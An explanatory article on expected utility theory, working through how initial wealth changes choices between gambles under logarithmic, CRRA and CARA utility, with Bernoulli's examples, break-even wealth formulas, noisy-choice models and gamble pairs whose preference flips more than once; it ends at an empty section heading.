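# How Initial Wealth Changes Choices Between Gambles Under Logarithmic and Constant-Relative-Risk-Aversion Utility

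## How initial wealth enters a choice between gambles

A gamble, or lottery, is a list of possible changes to a person's wealth, with the probability of each. Initial wealth, w, is what the person owns before choosing. It can determine whether a gamble is worth taking, so a person may turn down a gamble when poor and accept the same one when richer.

The idea goes back to the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who published it in Latin in 1738. In the English translation, *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), a very poor man gets a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay nothing or 20,000 ducats. Someone offers him 9,000 ducats for it. Mathematicians of the time valued a gamble by its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, which makes the ticket worth 10,000 ducats and the offer too low. Bernoulli thought the poor man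 would do well to sell anyway, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy at 9,000. If both judgements are right, no single price for the ticket is correct for everyone.

### Log utility and the price of the ticket

Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility of money, meaning its usefulness to the person, instead of the money itself. He assumed that a small gain adds utility in proportion to the gain and in inverse proportion to what the person already owns. To support this, he compared a man who has 100,000 ducats with a man who has 100,000 half-ducats. A ducat matters as much to the first man as a half-ducat does to the second, so gaining one ducat brings the second man twice as much utility. The assumption can be written as dy = b·dx/x, where y is utility, x is wealth and b is a constant. Adding up the small steps gives a logarithm, which is log utility, u(w) = ln w.

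Bernoulli did not think the rule held for everyone. A rich prisoner who owns 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that sum more highly than a poorer free man does. Modesti (2024), in *On Specimen Theoriae Novae de Mensura Sortis of Daniel Bernoulli*, finds the inverse proportion too restrictive and points out that Bernoulli's general construction works for any rising curve that flattens as wealth grows.

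Final wealth is initial wealth plus the outcome of the gamble. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of final wealth, weighted by the probabilities:

EU = p₁·u(w + x₁) + p₂·u(w + x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂, … are the outcomes and p₁, p₂, … are their probabilities. The theory predicts that a person picks the option with the higher EU.

Bernoulli put no wealth figures on the ticket, but his rule supplies them. Suppose the holder owns w ducats besides the ticket. If he keeps it he ends with w or w + 20,000, and if he sells he has w + 9,000 for certain. With logarithms, comparing average utilities at even odds comes down to comparing products, so selling is better when

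(w + 9,000)² > w(w + 20,000).

The w² terms cancel, leaving 81,000,000 > 2,000w. He should sell if he owns less than 40,500 ducats.

A person with initial wealth w who pays 9,000 for an even chance of 20,000 or nothing ends with w − 9,000 or w + 11,000. Under log utility, buying is at least as good as keeping w when (w − 9,000)(w + 11,000) ≥ w², which requires w of at least 49,500. This is the break-even wealth, the initial wealth at which the person is indifferent between the two options. For an even bet to win G or lose a smaller amount L, the break-even wealth under log utility is GL/(G − L).

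The two figures differ by the price, 9,000 ducats, because the seller already holds the ticket and his w counts only the rest of his wealth. A seller with 40,500 ducats and the ticket chooses between a certain 49,500 and an even chance of 40,500 or 60,500. A buyer with 49,500 ducats and no ticket faces the same choice.

Bernoulli worked through an insurance case with the same structure. A merchant, Caius, expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route, and insurance costs 800 rubles, though the average loss is only 500. Caius should insure if he owns less than about 5,043 rubles apart from the cargo. Whoever sells him the policy should own at least 14,243, which is 5,043 plus the 9,200 that the insurer stands to lose. Someone with 10,000 rubles should neither buy this insurance nor sell it.

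### Three things called "endowment"

The most a person would pay for the ticket can also be far below the least the same person would sell it for. Under log utility, a man with 100 ducats should pay at most 99.50 for the ticket, but if he already had it as well as the 100 ducats, he should accept any offer above about 1,318. With a million ducats instead of 100, both prices are close to 9,950 and about half a ducat apart. Bernoulli noticed this gap in another example and remarked that it is tiny when the fortune is large.

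The word "endowment" has at least three uses in writing on risk. Some economists use it for initial wealth. Experimenters use it for the money they give participants at the start of a session, which may or may not feel to participants like part of what they own. The "endowment effect" is the finding that people often ask more to give up an object, such as a mug, than they would pay to get it. This differs from the wealth effect just described, which is negligible for a mug because owning one makes nobody noticeably richer. Log utility therefore predicts almost no gap between the two prices, and a large gap needs some other explanation.

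### A flip is not an inconsistency

A flip is a change in which of two options a person prefers when only initial wealth changes. The person's ranking of final wealth stays the same. For example, someone with log utility prefers a final wealth of 9,100 ducats for certain to an even chance of 100 or 20,100, and also prefers an even chance of 1,000,000 or 1,020,000 to a certain 1,009,000. Both preferences hold whatever the person currently owns. An offer of 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of paying 0 or 20,000 gives a person who has 100 ducats the first choice and a person who has 1,000,000 the second.

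By this standard, a person is inconsistent if they choose differently between the same distributions of final wealth. Suppose a person has 40,000 ducats and the ticket on one occasion, and 49,000 ducats without the ticket on another. If the ticket's price is 9,000 ducats, the choice on both occasions is between a certain 49,000 and an even chance of 40,000 or 60,000. Log utility narrowly favours the certain amount, so the person should sell the ticket on the first occasion and decline to buy it on the second. Someone who sells on the first and buys on the second has no single ranking of final wealth. This can happen to people who judge outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, the amount from which they start counting, rather than as total wealth.

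Instead of using a single ranking of final wealth, a theory can give a person a separate set of preferences for each level of initial wealth, an approach that the economist Ariel Rubinstein discusses in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*. The person can then refuse a bet at one level and take it at another without contradiction, whatever the final amounts. But this approach has a problem when wealth changes partway through a choice. Rubinstein imagines a person who first receives $1,000 and then faces a coin toss to win $11 or lose $10, with a last chance to call it off. The person's preferences at wealth 0 and at wealth 1,000 may differ on whether to accept the toss, and the theory doesn't specify which set applies. A single ranking of final wealth avoids this problem because final wealth already includes the $1,000.

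### Measuring risk aversion

How often flips happen, and in which direction, depends on how the utility curve bends. The second derivative u'' is the obvious measure of bend, but it will not do. Multiply a utility function by ten and every choice stays the same while u'' becomes ten times as large, which is why Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, rules it out. Dividing by the slope u' removes the problem. Two Americans, the economist Kenneth Arrow and the statistician John Pratt, reached the resulting measures independently in the early 1960s, Arrow in a lecture in Helsinki in 1963 and Pratt in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, published in 1964. They are:

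- absolute risk aversion, A(w) = −u''(w)/u'(w)
- relative risk aversion, R(w) = w·A(w)

Yaari explains in *Kenneth J. Arrow's Work on Coping with Risk and Uncertainty* that absolute risk aversion measures the dislike of gambles whose stakes are fixed amounts of money, while relative risk aversion measures the dislike of gambles whose stakes are percentages of current wealth.

Absolute risk aversion also determines the approximate risk premium for a small gamble, which is the expected value, in ducats, that a person would give up to avoid the risk. For a fair gamble, one whose average outcome is zero, with a small variance σ², the premium π is defined so that u(w − π) equals the expected utility of taking the gamble. The left side is roughly u(w) − π·u'(w) and the right side is roughly u(w) + ½σ²·u''(w), so π is about ½σ²·A(w). A reading note on Pratt's paper, *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in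 the small and in the large* (2024), sets out these steps.

One of Bernoulli's examples shows how good the approximation is. A player with 100 ducats stakes 50 on a fair coin toss. By the log rule, his position is then worth a little less than 87 ducats, a loss of 13.4. The formula gives a loss of 12.5, which is half the variance of 2,500 times the absolute risk aversion, 1/w under log utility. For a player with 200 ducats, the same bet causes about half the loss, 6.35 ducats by the log rule and 6.25 by the formula.

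Three kinds of utility function come up constantly:

| Utility | u(w) | Absolute risk aversion | Relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | ln w | 1/w | 1 |
| CRRA (constant relative risk aversion) | w^(1−g)/(1−g) | g/w | g |
| CARA (constant absolute risk aversion) | −e^(−cw) | c | cw |

In the CRRA family, the coefficient g sets how cautious the person is. At g = 0, the person cares only about expected value. At g = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so log utility is used instead. The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed the square root, g = ½, in a 1728 letter that Bernoulli quotes in his paper. Cramer took the root of the prize alone, without adding what the player owned, so he valued a gamble the same for rich and poor.

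The value of g determines how large a gain must be to make up for an even chance of losing half of one's wealth. At g = 0 the gain must raise wealth by half, and at g = ½ by about two thirds. Under log utility it must double wealth, a case Lynn works through in *Daniel Bernoulli's Utility*. At g = 2 no gain is large enough. These results are the same at every level of wealth, because under CRRA utility scaling all final amounts by the same factor never changes a choice.

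CARA utility has the corresponding property for money added to wealth. Because e^(−c(w + x)) = e^(−cw)·e^(−cx), initial wealth multiplies the expected utility of every option by the same number and drops out of the comparison. With c = 0.00002, Bernoulli's ticket is worth about 9,007 ducats to both the pauper and the rich man. Both would refuse to sell it for 9,000, and both would buy it at that price if they could raise the money. With c = 0.0001, it is worth about 5,662 to both. Initial wealth therefore never reverses a choice between fixed money gambles under CARA utility, which makes CARA a useful benchmark.

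All three functions describe choices. There is an old dispute over whether they also measure satisfaction, as Bernoulli believed. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that a person's attitude to risk depends on both the falling value of extra money and a separate attitude to "pure risk". This distinction does not affect the calculation of flips, which uses only the curvature of u.

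The definition of w matters much more. Bernoulli included earning power, so a beggar who collects ten ducats a year and would not give up begging for less than a hundred has wealth of a hundred ducats, though he owns nothing in the ordinary sense. Modern studies differ on what they include, and Meyer and Meyer show that the definition can change measured relative risk aversion by an order of magnitude and even reverse whether it rises or falls with wealth. For example, a person with log utility over $100,000 in savings plus $900,000 in future earnings has relative risk aversion of 1. A researcher who counts only the savings will measure 0.1 and find that it rises as the savings grow, even though relative risk aversion over total wealth stays at 1. Two estimates of g are comparable only if they use the same definition of w.

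### Decreasing absolute risk aversion

A person has decreasing absolute risk aversion if A(w) falls as w rises. Log and CRRA utility both have this property, since 1/w and g/w shrink as wealth grows. Nielsen (2003), in *Monotone Risk Aversion*, gives two equivalent descriptions of the property in terms of behaviour. The risk premium for any given gamble falls as the person gets richer, and a person who accepts a gamble at one level of wealth accepts it at every higher level. So when the alternative is not gambling, growing richer can turn a refusal into an acceptance but never an acceptance into a refusal. Crawford proves the equivalence by treating the same person at two levels of wealth as two people, then applying the theorem that compares a more cautious person with a less cautious one.

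Expected utility theory does not require absolute risk aversion to fall as wealth rises. Quadratic utility, u(w) = w − bw² with b small and positive, has absolute risk aversion 2b/(1 − 2bw), which rises with wealth until utility peaks. Someone with this utility function would refuse some bets when rich that they would accept when poor. Arrow thought it more reasonable that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth while relative risk aversion rises, and Yaari notes that economists who accept this have to give up quadratic utility. CRRA utility has the first property but not the second, because it holds relative risk aversion constant.

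## The wealth at which a refused gamble becomes acceptable

Under log or CRRA utility, the break-even wealth depends on the gamble and the coefficient g. For simple gambles, a few lines of algebra give it exactly.

### An even chance to win or lose

Suppose a person with log utility has an even chance to win G or lose L, where G is larger than L. The bet beats keeping w when

½ ln(w + G) + ½ ln(w − L) > ln w.

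Doubling both sides and removing the logarithms gives (w + G)(w − L) > w². The w² terms cancel, leaving w(G − L) > GL, so the person accepts when

w > GL/(G − L).

For an even chance to win $110 or lose $100, the break-even wealth under logarithmic utility is 11,000/10, or $1,100. A person with $1,000 would end with $1,110 or $900. The product of those amounts is 999,000, which is less than the square of the starting wealth, 1,000,000, so the person refuses. At $1,200 the product is 1,441,000, slightly more than the square of 1,440,000, so the person accepts.

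The break-even wealth is very sensitive to the gap between the gain and the loss. Raising the gain from $110 to $120 cuts it from $1,100 to $600, and lowering the gain to $101 raises it to $10,100. If the gain equals the loss, no amount of wealth makes the gamble acceptable.

With uneven odds, the same steps give (w + G)^p · (w − L)^(1−p) > w, where p is the probability of winning. This usually has no simple algebraic solution, but a computer can solve it quickly. The problem set *Expected utility theory problems* includes a bet with a 60% chance of winning $100 and a 40% chance of losing $100, for which the break-even wealth is $256.81. In another problem, Penny, who has log utility and $300, accepts a 60% chance of winning $150 against a 40% chance of losing $100. When her wealth falls to $150, she refuses the same bet, because she is now below its break-even wealth of about $158.

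### More and less cautious people

At g = 2, CRRA utility is −1/w. The person accepts a 50–50 bet when 1/(w + G) + 1/(w − L) is less than 2/w, which simplifies to w > 2GL/(G − L). This threshold is twice the one for log utility, or $2,200 for the $110 bet.

At g = ½, utility is proportional to the square root of wealth, and the break-even wealth is (G + L)²/(8(G − L)), or $551.25 for the same bet. This formula holds only while the gain is less than three times the loss. For larger gains, a person with square-root utility accepts the bet at every wealth that covers the loss. Hart (2011), in *Comparing Risks by Acceptance and Rejection*, gives the example of an even chance to win $4 or lose $1, which this person never refuses.

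An approximation covers other values of g and other odds. Write m for the average outcome of the gamble and s for the average of the squared outcomes. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, replaces the utility curve near w with a parabola, which gives

expected utility ≈ u(w) + m·u'(w) + ½s·u''(w).

The person is indifferent when the last two terms cancel, and this happens when absolute risk aversion equals 2m/s. Under CRRA utility absolute risk aversion is g/w, so

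break-even wealth ≈ g·s/(2m).

For the $110 bet, m is 5 and s is 11,050, so the approximation is 1,105 times g. For an even chance to win $200 or lose $100, the approximation is 250 times g. The table compares these approximations with the exact figures, in dollars.

| g | Win 110 or lose 100: exact | Approximate | Win 200 or lose 100: exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 551 | 553 | 113 | 125 |
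| 1 (log) | 1,100 | 1,105 | 200 | 250 |
| 1.5 | 1,650 | 1,658 | 299 | 375 |
| 2 | 2,200 | 2,210 | 400 | 500 |
| 3 | 3,301 | 3,315 | 605 | 750 |

The approximation is within 1% for the $110 bet, because the stakes are a modest share of wealth at the break-even point. For the $200 bet it is 11% to 26% too high. A person with log utility is indifferent to that bet when the possible loss is half their wealth, and a parabola fits the utility curve badly over so wide a range. The approximation can also be too low, as in the 60:40 gamble on $100, where it gives $250 instead of $256.81.

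Running the same calculation in reverse gives the values of g that would explain a refusal. Whelan finds that a person with $10,001 who turns down an even chance to win $200 or lose $100 must have g above 48.

### A sure $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000

A person with log utility can choose between $240 for sure and a 25% chance of $1,000, which is worth $250 on average. With $1,000 of initial wealth, the gamble is as good as a certain gain of $189, so the person takes the $240. With $100,000, it is as good as a certain gain of $249, so the person takes the gamble.

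The break-even wealth solves

(w + 240)⁴ = w³(w + 1,000).

The w⁴ terms cancel, leaving a cubic equation with one positive solution, about $8,798. The threshold wealth is about $4,201 at g = ½ and exactly $18,000 at g = 2.

When both options change wealth, the switch comes at a wealth of approximately g times the difference in their average squared changes, divided by twice the difference in their average changes. Under log utility this gives 192,400/20, or $9,620, about 9% above the exact value of $8,798. The $10 advantage in average value is small compared with the extra risk, so the switch comes at a wealth many times larger than the prize. A student with $1,000 in the bank could be below or above $8,798, depending on whether w includes future earnings.

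### Multiplying wealth and stakes together

Suppose wealth and every outcome are multiplied by the same positive number k. Under CRRA utility with g other than 1,

u(k(w + x)) = k^(1−g) · u(w + x).

The factor k^(1−g) is positive and the same for every outcome, so it multiplies each option's expected utility equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Under log utility, ln(k(w + x)) = ln k + ln(w + x), so each option's expected utility changes by the same constant, ln k, and the ranking again does not change.

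Break-even wealth is therefore proportional to the stakes. For a person with log utility, the $110 bet becomes acceptable at a wealth of $1,100, and an even chance to win $1,100 or lose $1,000 becomes acceptable at $11,000.

Initial wealth doesn't affect whether a person with log or CRRA utility accepts a gamble whose outcomes are fixed shares of wealth. If the outcomes are r₁·w, r₂·w and so on, final wealth is w(1 + r₁), w(1 + r₂) and so on, and w factors out of the comparison. For example, a person with log utility accepts an even chance to gain 12% of their wealth or lose 10% of it at every wealth, because 1.12 × 0.90 = 1.008, which exceeds 1. A person with g = 2 refuses this gamble at every wealth. If the gain is only 11%, the product is 0.999, and the person with log utility also refuses at every wealth.

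This depends on relative risk aversion being constant. Crawford shows that if relative risk aversion falls with wealth, the sure return a person finds as good as a given percentage gamble rises with wealth. If it rises, a person may accept a percentage gamble when poor and refuse it when rich.

Foster and Hart (2013), in *A wealth-requirement axiomatization of riskiness*, arrive at the same family of utility functions from a different starting point. They look for a measure of how much wealth a person ought to have before taking a given gamble, and they set four conditions:

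- Only the outcomes and their probabilities matter.
- Multiplying the outcomes by a number multiplies the required wealth by that number.
- Making some outcomes worse raises the required wealth.
- If a person always has exactly the required wealth for each follow-up gamble, the requirement for the whole sequence is the same as for the first gamble.

An example with log utility illustrates the last condition. An even chance to win $200 or lose $100 has a break-even wealth of $200. A person who starts with $200 has $400 or $100 after the first gamble. After a win, they face an even chance to win $400 or lose $200, which has a break-even wealth of $400. After a loss, they face an even chance to win $100 or lose $50, which has a break-even wealth of $100. The final amounts are $800, $200, $200 and $50, all equally likely. Their product is 200⁴, so the whole sequence also has a break-even wealth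 of $200.

Foster and Hart prove that the only measures satisfying all four conditions are the break-even wealths of CRRA utility with g of at least 1. Of these, log utility gives the lowest break-even wealth for every gamble. Values of g below 1 do not qualify because some gambles then have no break-even wealth, as with Hart's $4 and $1 bet.

### When adding wealth changes nothing

Under CARA utility, initial wealth does not affect whether a person accepts a gamble with fixed money stakes, so the gamble has a critical value of the coefficient c instead of a break-even wealth. People refuse the gamble if their c is above this value and accept it if their c is below.

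For an even chance to win $200 or lose $100, the critical level of c solves e^(−200c) + e^(100c) = 2. Substituting z = e^(100c) gives z³ − 2z² + 1 = 0. The relevant root is the golden ratio, about 1.618, so c ≈ 0.0048. For the $110 bet, the critical level is about 0.00091. A person with c = 0.001 therefore refuses the $110 bet whether they have $500 or $5 billion.

The two families are closely related when people are very cautious. Foster and Hart show that as g grows, break-even wealth divided by g approaches 1/c, where c is the critical level for that gamble. For the $200 bet, 1/c is about $208, and $10,001 divided by $208 is about 48, which matches Whelan's figure.

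Apart from risk neutrality, only CARA utility makes wealth irrelevant to all fixed money gambles, because absolute risk aversion determines the utility function up to changes of scale that do not affect choices. *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large* gives Pratt's formula, in which the slope of utility is e raised to minus the integral of absolute risk aversion. If absolute risk aversion is a constant c, the slope is e^(−cw) and utility is exponential. If it is g/w, the slope is w^(−g), which gives the CRRA family.

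Under CARA utility, a person's wealth does affect whether they accept a gamble on a share of that wealth, because their relative risk aversion, cw, rises with their wealth w. With c = 0.0001, a person accepts an even chance to gain 12% or lose 10% of their wealth when they own less than about $16,600, and refuses it when they own more.

### At most one flip against a sure amount

Pratt's result covers every utility function with decreasing absolute risk aversion, not only the CRRA family. In a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, the preference can switch at most once as wealth rises, and only from the sure amount to the gamble.

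The proof uses the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure gain that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Let the person have wealth w₁ at one time and a higher wealth w₂ at another, with certainty equivalents c₁ and c₂. When absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, u(w₁ + x) is a concave function ρ of u(w₂ + x), meaning that ρ rises but flattens. The average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average, so

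u(w₁ + c₁) = E[ρ(u(w₂ + x))] ≤ ρ(E[u(w₂ + x)]) = ρ(u(w₂ + c₂)) = u(w₁ + c₂),

where E stands for the average. Since u rises with wealth, c₁ is no greater than c₂. The certainty equivalent only goes up as the person gets richer, so it can pass a fixed sure amount only once.

For a 25% chance of $1,000 under log utility, the certainty equivalent is about $82 at a wealth of $100, $189 at $1,000, $241 at $10,000 and $249 at $100,000. It approaches $250 but never reaches it. For any sure amount between $0 and $250, the person therefore switches from the sure amount to the gamble at exactly one level of wealth, and the person always prefers a sure $250 or more to the gamble. Under square-root utility, the certainty equivalent is already $62.50 at zero wealth, so a person offered a smaller sure amount always takes the gamble.

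A choice may also never flip because the person refuses the gamble at every level of wealth. Hart describes a utility function that is logarithmic up to some level of wealth and exponential above it. Its absolute risk aversion falls at first and then stays at a positive constant. If that constant is 0.005, the person never accepts an even chance to win $200 or lose $100, however rich they become. This cannot happen under CRRA utility, because g/w falls towards zero as wealth grows, so every gamble with a positive average eventually becomes acceptable.

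Insurance works the same way, with the premium as the sure option. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, report Pratt's remark that many people would feel they ought to pay less to insure against a given risk as their assets grow. Under log utility, a person with $10,000 who faces a 10% chance of losing $1,000 would pay up to $104.81 for full cover, while a person with $100,000 would pay up to $100.45. At a premium of $102, the poorer person buys the policy and the richer one does not. Zeckhauser and Keeler also consider a larger possible loss at the same wealth. Under log, power and exponential utility, the premium then grows faster than the loss. Under log utility, the person with $10,000 would pay up to $220.67 to insure against a 10% chance of losing $2,000, which is more than twice the $104.81 for a $1,000 loss.

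Pratt's result holds only when one option is certain. If both are gambles, even a person with decreasing absolute risk aversion can switch between them more than once as wealth rises, as Bell showed in 1988 in *One-Switch Utility Functions and a Measure of Risk*.

### Very rich and close to ruin

With enough wealth, a person with CRRA utility chooses between fixed gambles by expected value, because the utility curve is almost straight over the range of the payoffs. If two options have the same expected value, the curvature still determines the choice. For example, a person with log utility prefers $250 for sure to a 25% chance of $1,000 at every level of wealth, though the preference becomes very slight as wealth grows.

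At the other extreme, wealth is barely enough to cover the possible loss. Solving the log rule for the gain shows what a person needs in return for an even chance of losing L:

G > wL/(w − L).

Under logarithmic utility, a person who might lose $100 needs a possible gain above $110 at a wealth of $1,100, above $1,100 at a wealth of $110, and above $10,100 at a wealth of $101. The required gain grows without limit as wealth approaches $100, so for any fixed gain, the person refuses the gamble once wealth is close enough to $100. At g = 2, no gain is enough if wealth is $200 or less. At g = ½, any gain above $300 is enough even for a person whose whole wealth is $100.

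How much a small chance of near-ruin matters depends heavily on g. Suppose a person with $10,000 faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of being left with $1. The average loss is about $10. To remove the risk, the person would pay up to about $20 with square-root utility (g = 0.5), $92 with log utility (g = 1), and $9,091 at g = 2.

Whelan points out that people with g above 1 would never take a gamble that might leave them with almost nothing, however small the chance. He suggests counting future labour income in w, so that a person could lose all their savings in a gamble without their wealth falling close to zero.

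### Noisy choices

All these results assume that a person always picks the option with the higher expected utility. Real choices are less consistent, so economists who estimate risk aversion usually add noise. In the most common models, such as logit and probit, the probability of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their expected utilities. It is one half when the difference is zero and rises as the difference grows.

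With noise, the switch from refusing to accepting is gradual. At the break-even wealth the person accepts half the time, and just above it a little more than half. The size of the utility difference matters as well as its sign, and under CRRA utility the difference between taking a fixed gamble and refusing it shrinks towards zero as wealth grows. For the $110 bet under log utility, the difference is largest at a wealth of $2,200. Suppose a person has the same logit noise at every level of wealth and accepts this bet 90% of the time at $2,200. The model then predicts that they accept it about 69% of the time at $11,000 and barely more than half the time at $1 million, even though taking the bet still gives them higher expected utility.

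Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, study a related problem in comparing two people. In their example, Anne has a CRRA coefficient of 0.8 and Bob 0.3, and Anne's choices are less noisy. Each chooses between a sure amount and a gamble with the same average payoff. The table gives the probability that each takes the sure amount, at the original stakes and with all amounts tripled.

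| Sure amount or even gamble | Anne | Bob | Anne, tripled | Bob, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, or 4 and 12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| 10, or 4 and 16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| 14, or 6 and 22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

Anne is more cautious than Bob and chooses the safe option more often at the original stakes, but Bob chooses it more often at triple stakes. The scaling rule keeps each person's ranking of the options the same. However, tripling the stakes multiplies utility differences by 3^(1−g), which is about 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob, so Bob's choices become more decisive much faster than hers.

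A similar reversal occurs under CARA utility when both people become richer. Adding an amount x to wealth multiplies utility differences by e^(−cx), which shrinks them faster for the more cautious person. That person's choices therefore approach 50–50 sooner, even though neither person's ranking of the gambles changes.

Sung and Wincelberg prove that the problem persists when each person has their own kind of noise, when the model uses certainty equivalents instead of utilities, and when noise varies from one pair of options to another, provided similar pairs have similar noise. The problem comes from the pair of utility functions. If the second derivative of the less cautious person's utility, divided by that of the more cautious person's, can become arbitrarily large, some pair of options always produces a reversal. For two CRRA functions with coefficients a and b, where a is larger, this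 ratio is (b/a)x^(a−b), which increases without limit as x grows.

The ratio stays bounded if both people have the same g and differ only in a fixed amount added to their prizes. Economists call this family equicautious HARA utility. If the added amount is initial wealth, differences in caution that come only from wealth do not make reversals unavoidable, but differences in g do. Mixtures of two CRRA or two CARA functions, with a different weight for each person, also avoid the problem.

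Another approach keeps CRRA utility but treats a person as if they drew a new g at random for each choice. At wealth w the person then accepts the $110 bet whenever the drawn g is below roughly w/1,100, so the probability of accepting rises steadily with wealth instead of falling back towards one half. But as long as every possible g is positive, the model predicts that a person never chooses the riskier of two options with the same average payoff. People sometimes do, and Sung and Wincelberg cite a 2017 experimental study by Bruner that uses how often they do to measure noise.

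## Why a choice between two gambles can flip more than once

Pratt's one-flip result assumes that one option is certain. When both are risky, a person with log utility can switch from one gamble to the other as they get richer, and then switch back.

### A choice that flips twice

Gamble X pays $2,000, $3,000 or $13,000, each with probability one third. Gamble Y pays $1,000 with probability one third and $8,000 with probability two thirds. With all amounts in thousands of dollars, a person with log utility prefers X when

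(w + 2)(w + 3)(w + 13) > (w + 1)(w + 8)(w + 8).

The left side multiplies out to w³ + 18w² + 71w + 78 and the right side to w³ + 17w² + 80w + 64. The left side minus the right side is w² − 9w + 14, which equals (w − 2)(w − 7). This is negative only when w is between 2 and 7. The person therefore chooses X if their initial wealth is below $2,000, Y if it is between $2,000 and $7,000, and X again if it is above $7,000.

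The table checks one wealth level in each range. The last two columns give the certainty equivalents of the two gambles.

| Wealth | Product for X | Product for Y | Choice | X is worth | Y is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 168 | 162 | X | $4,518 | $4,451 |
| $5,000 | 1,008 | 1,014 | Y | $5,027 | $5,046 |
| $10,000 | 3,588 | 3,564 | X | $5,309 | $5,275 |

X has the higher mean, $6,000 against about $5,667, and the better worst outcome, $2,000 against $1,000. Y has the smaller spread, with a standard deviation of about $3,300 against $4,970. A person with $1,000 chooses X mainly for its better worst outcome, which would leave them with $3,000 rather than $2,000. At $5,000, the worst outcomes would leave $7,000 with X and $6,000 with Y. These are closer in proportion, so Y's two-in-three chance of reaching $13,000 counts for more, and the person chooses Y. At $10,000, the utility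 curve is straighter over the range of the prizes, and the person chooses X for its higher mean.

The flip at $2,000 is the surprising one, because the person switches to the gamble with the lower mean even though their absolute risk aversion falls as they get richer.

The parabola approximation from the previous section does not reproduce this flip. It uses only each gamble's average outcome and average squared outcome, so under CRRA utility it never produces more than one switch. Here it gives a switch at $26,500.

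The number of flips also depends on g. With square-root utility (g = 0.5), the person prefers X to Y at every wealth. At g = 2, the preference flips twice, at wealths of about $3,470 and $24,980.

### How many flips are possible

If each gamble has n equally likely outcomes, a person with log utility and initial wealth w prefers the gamble with the larger product of its n possible final wealths. Both products begin with wⁿ, so their difference is a polynomial in w of degree at most n − 1. It crosses zero at most n − 1 times, so the person's choice can flip at most n − 1 times as w increases. If the two gambles also have the same mean, the wⁿ⁻¹ terms cancel too and the limit is n − 2.

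Two even-odds gambles with two outcomes each therefore flip at most once. For prizes x₁ and x₂ against y₁ and y₂, the break-even wealth is

w = (y₁y₂ − x₁x₂)/(x₁ + x₂ − y₁ − y₂).

A person with log utility prefers an even chance of $2,000 or $4,000 to an even chance of $1,000 or $6,000 when their initial wealth is less than $2,000, and prefers the second gamble when it is more.

For every n, some pair of gambles reaches the limit of n − 1 flips. The first gamble can be any gamble with n different positive prizes, and the flips can be placed at any n − 1 different wealth levels a, b and so on. Subtracting a small multiple of (w − a)(w − b)… from the first gamble's product gives the second gamble's product. If the multiple is small enough, the result still splits into n factors of the form w + y, and the values of y are the second gamble's prizes. For example, subtracting (w − 2)(w − 7) from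 the product for X gives the product for Y.

With uneven odds, even gambles with two outcomes each can flip twice. Li (2022), in *One-switch Utility Functions and Applications*, works through a textbook example:

- Gamble A pays $10,000 with probability 0.2 and $1,000 with probability 0.8.
- Gamble B pays $3,000 with probability 0.9 and loses $2,000 with probability 0.1.

Li finds that a person with log utility prefers A at a wealth of $2,500, B at $5,000 and A again at $10,000. The person is indifferent between the two gambles at about $3,400 and $9,040.

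A different argument limits the number of flips when the odds are uneven. Let k be the number of different amounts across the two gambles. The slope of the difference in expected utility with respect to w is a fraction whose numerator has degree at most k − 2, so the difference has at most k − 2 turning points. The difference shrinks to zero at very high wealth, so a turning point must follow each flip. There are therefore at most k − 2 flips. In Li's example k is 4, so at most two flips are possible. When the choice is between a two-outcome gamble and a sure amount, k is 3 and at most one flip is possible, which matches Pratt's result.

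### Bell's question

David Bell's *One-Switch Utility Functions and a Measure of Risk* asks which utility functions rule out a second flip for every pair of gambles. As Anchugina (2017) states the condition in *One-Switch Discount Functions*, for any two gambles, either the ranking is the same at every wealth, or one gamble is strictly preferred below a single critical wealth and the other is strictly preferred above it. Under expected utility, only four families of functions meet this condition. In the formulas below, a, b, c and d are constants.

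| Family | u(w) | Absolute risk aversion as wealth rises |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | aw² + bw + c | Rises |
| Linear times exponential | (aw + b)e^(cw) | Rises |
| Sum of two exponentials ("sumex") | ae^(bw) + ce^(dw) | Rises or falls, depending on the constants |
| Linear plus exponential ("linex") | aw + be^(cw) | Falls if a is positive and b and c are negative |

With these families, a preference between two gambles can flip at most once as wealth w changes, because the difference between their expected utilities changes sign at most once. For a quadratic function, the difference is a straight line in w. For linear times exponential, it is a straight line multiplied by a positive exponential, as Anchugina's proof shows in the parallel case of delayed payments. For linear plus exponential, it is a constant plus a multiple of e^(cw), and a sum of two exponentials gives the same form after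 dividing by one of them.

All four families solve the equation u''' = p·u'' + q·u' for some constants p and q, but log utility does not. Its first three derivatives are 1/w, −1/w² and 2/w³, so the equation would require 2 = −pw + qw² at every wealth level w, which is impossible for constant p and q. The same substitution rules out CRRA utility for every positive g.

A formula for the logarithm gives a more intuitive reason:

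ln w = ∫₀^∞ (e^(−s) − e^(−sw))/s ds.

Log utility is a blend of CARA functions, one for each positive risk-aversion coefficient s. Each CARA function ranks X and Y the same way at all wealth levels. A person with CARA utility prefers X if s is below about 0.000058 or above about 0.00041, and Y if s lies in between. As wealth w grows, the factor e^(−sw) shifts the weight in the blend towards smaller coefficients. The log preference therefore starts at X, where large coefficients dominate, changes to Y as the middle ones take over, and returns to X when the small ones do. A blend of only two CARA functions can flip only once, from one function's ranking to the other's.

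### Why the linear-plus-exponential form attracted attention

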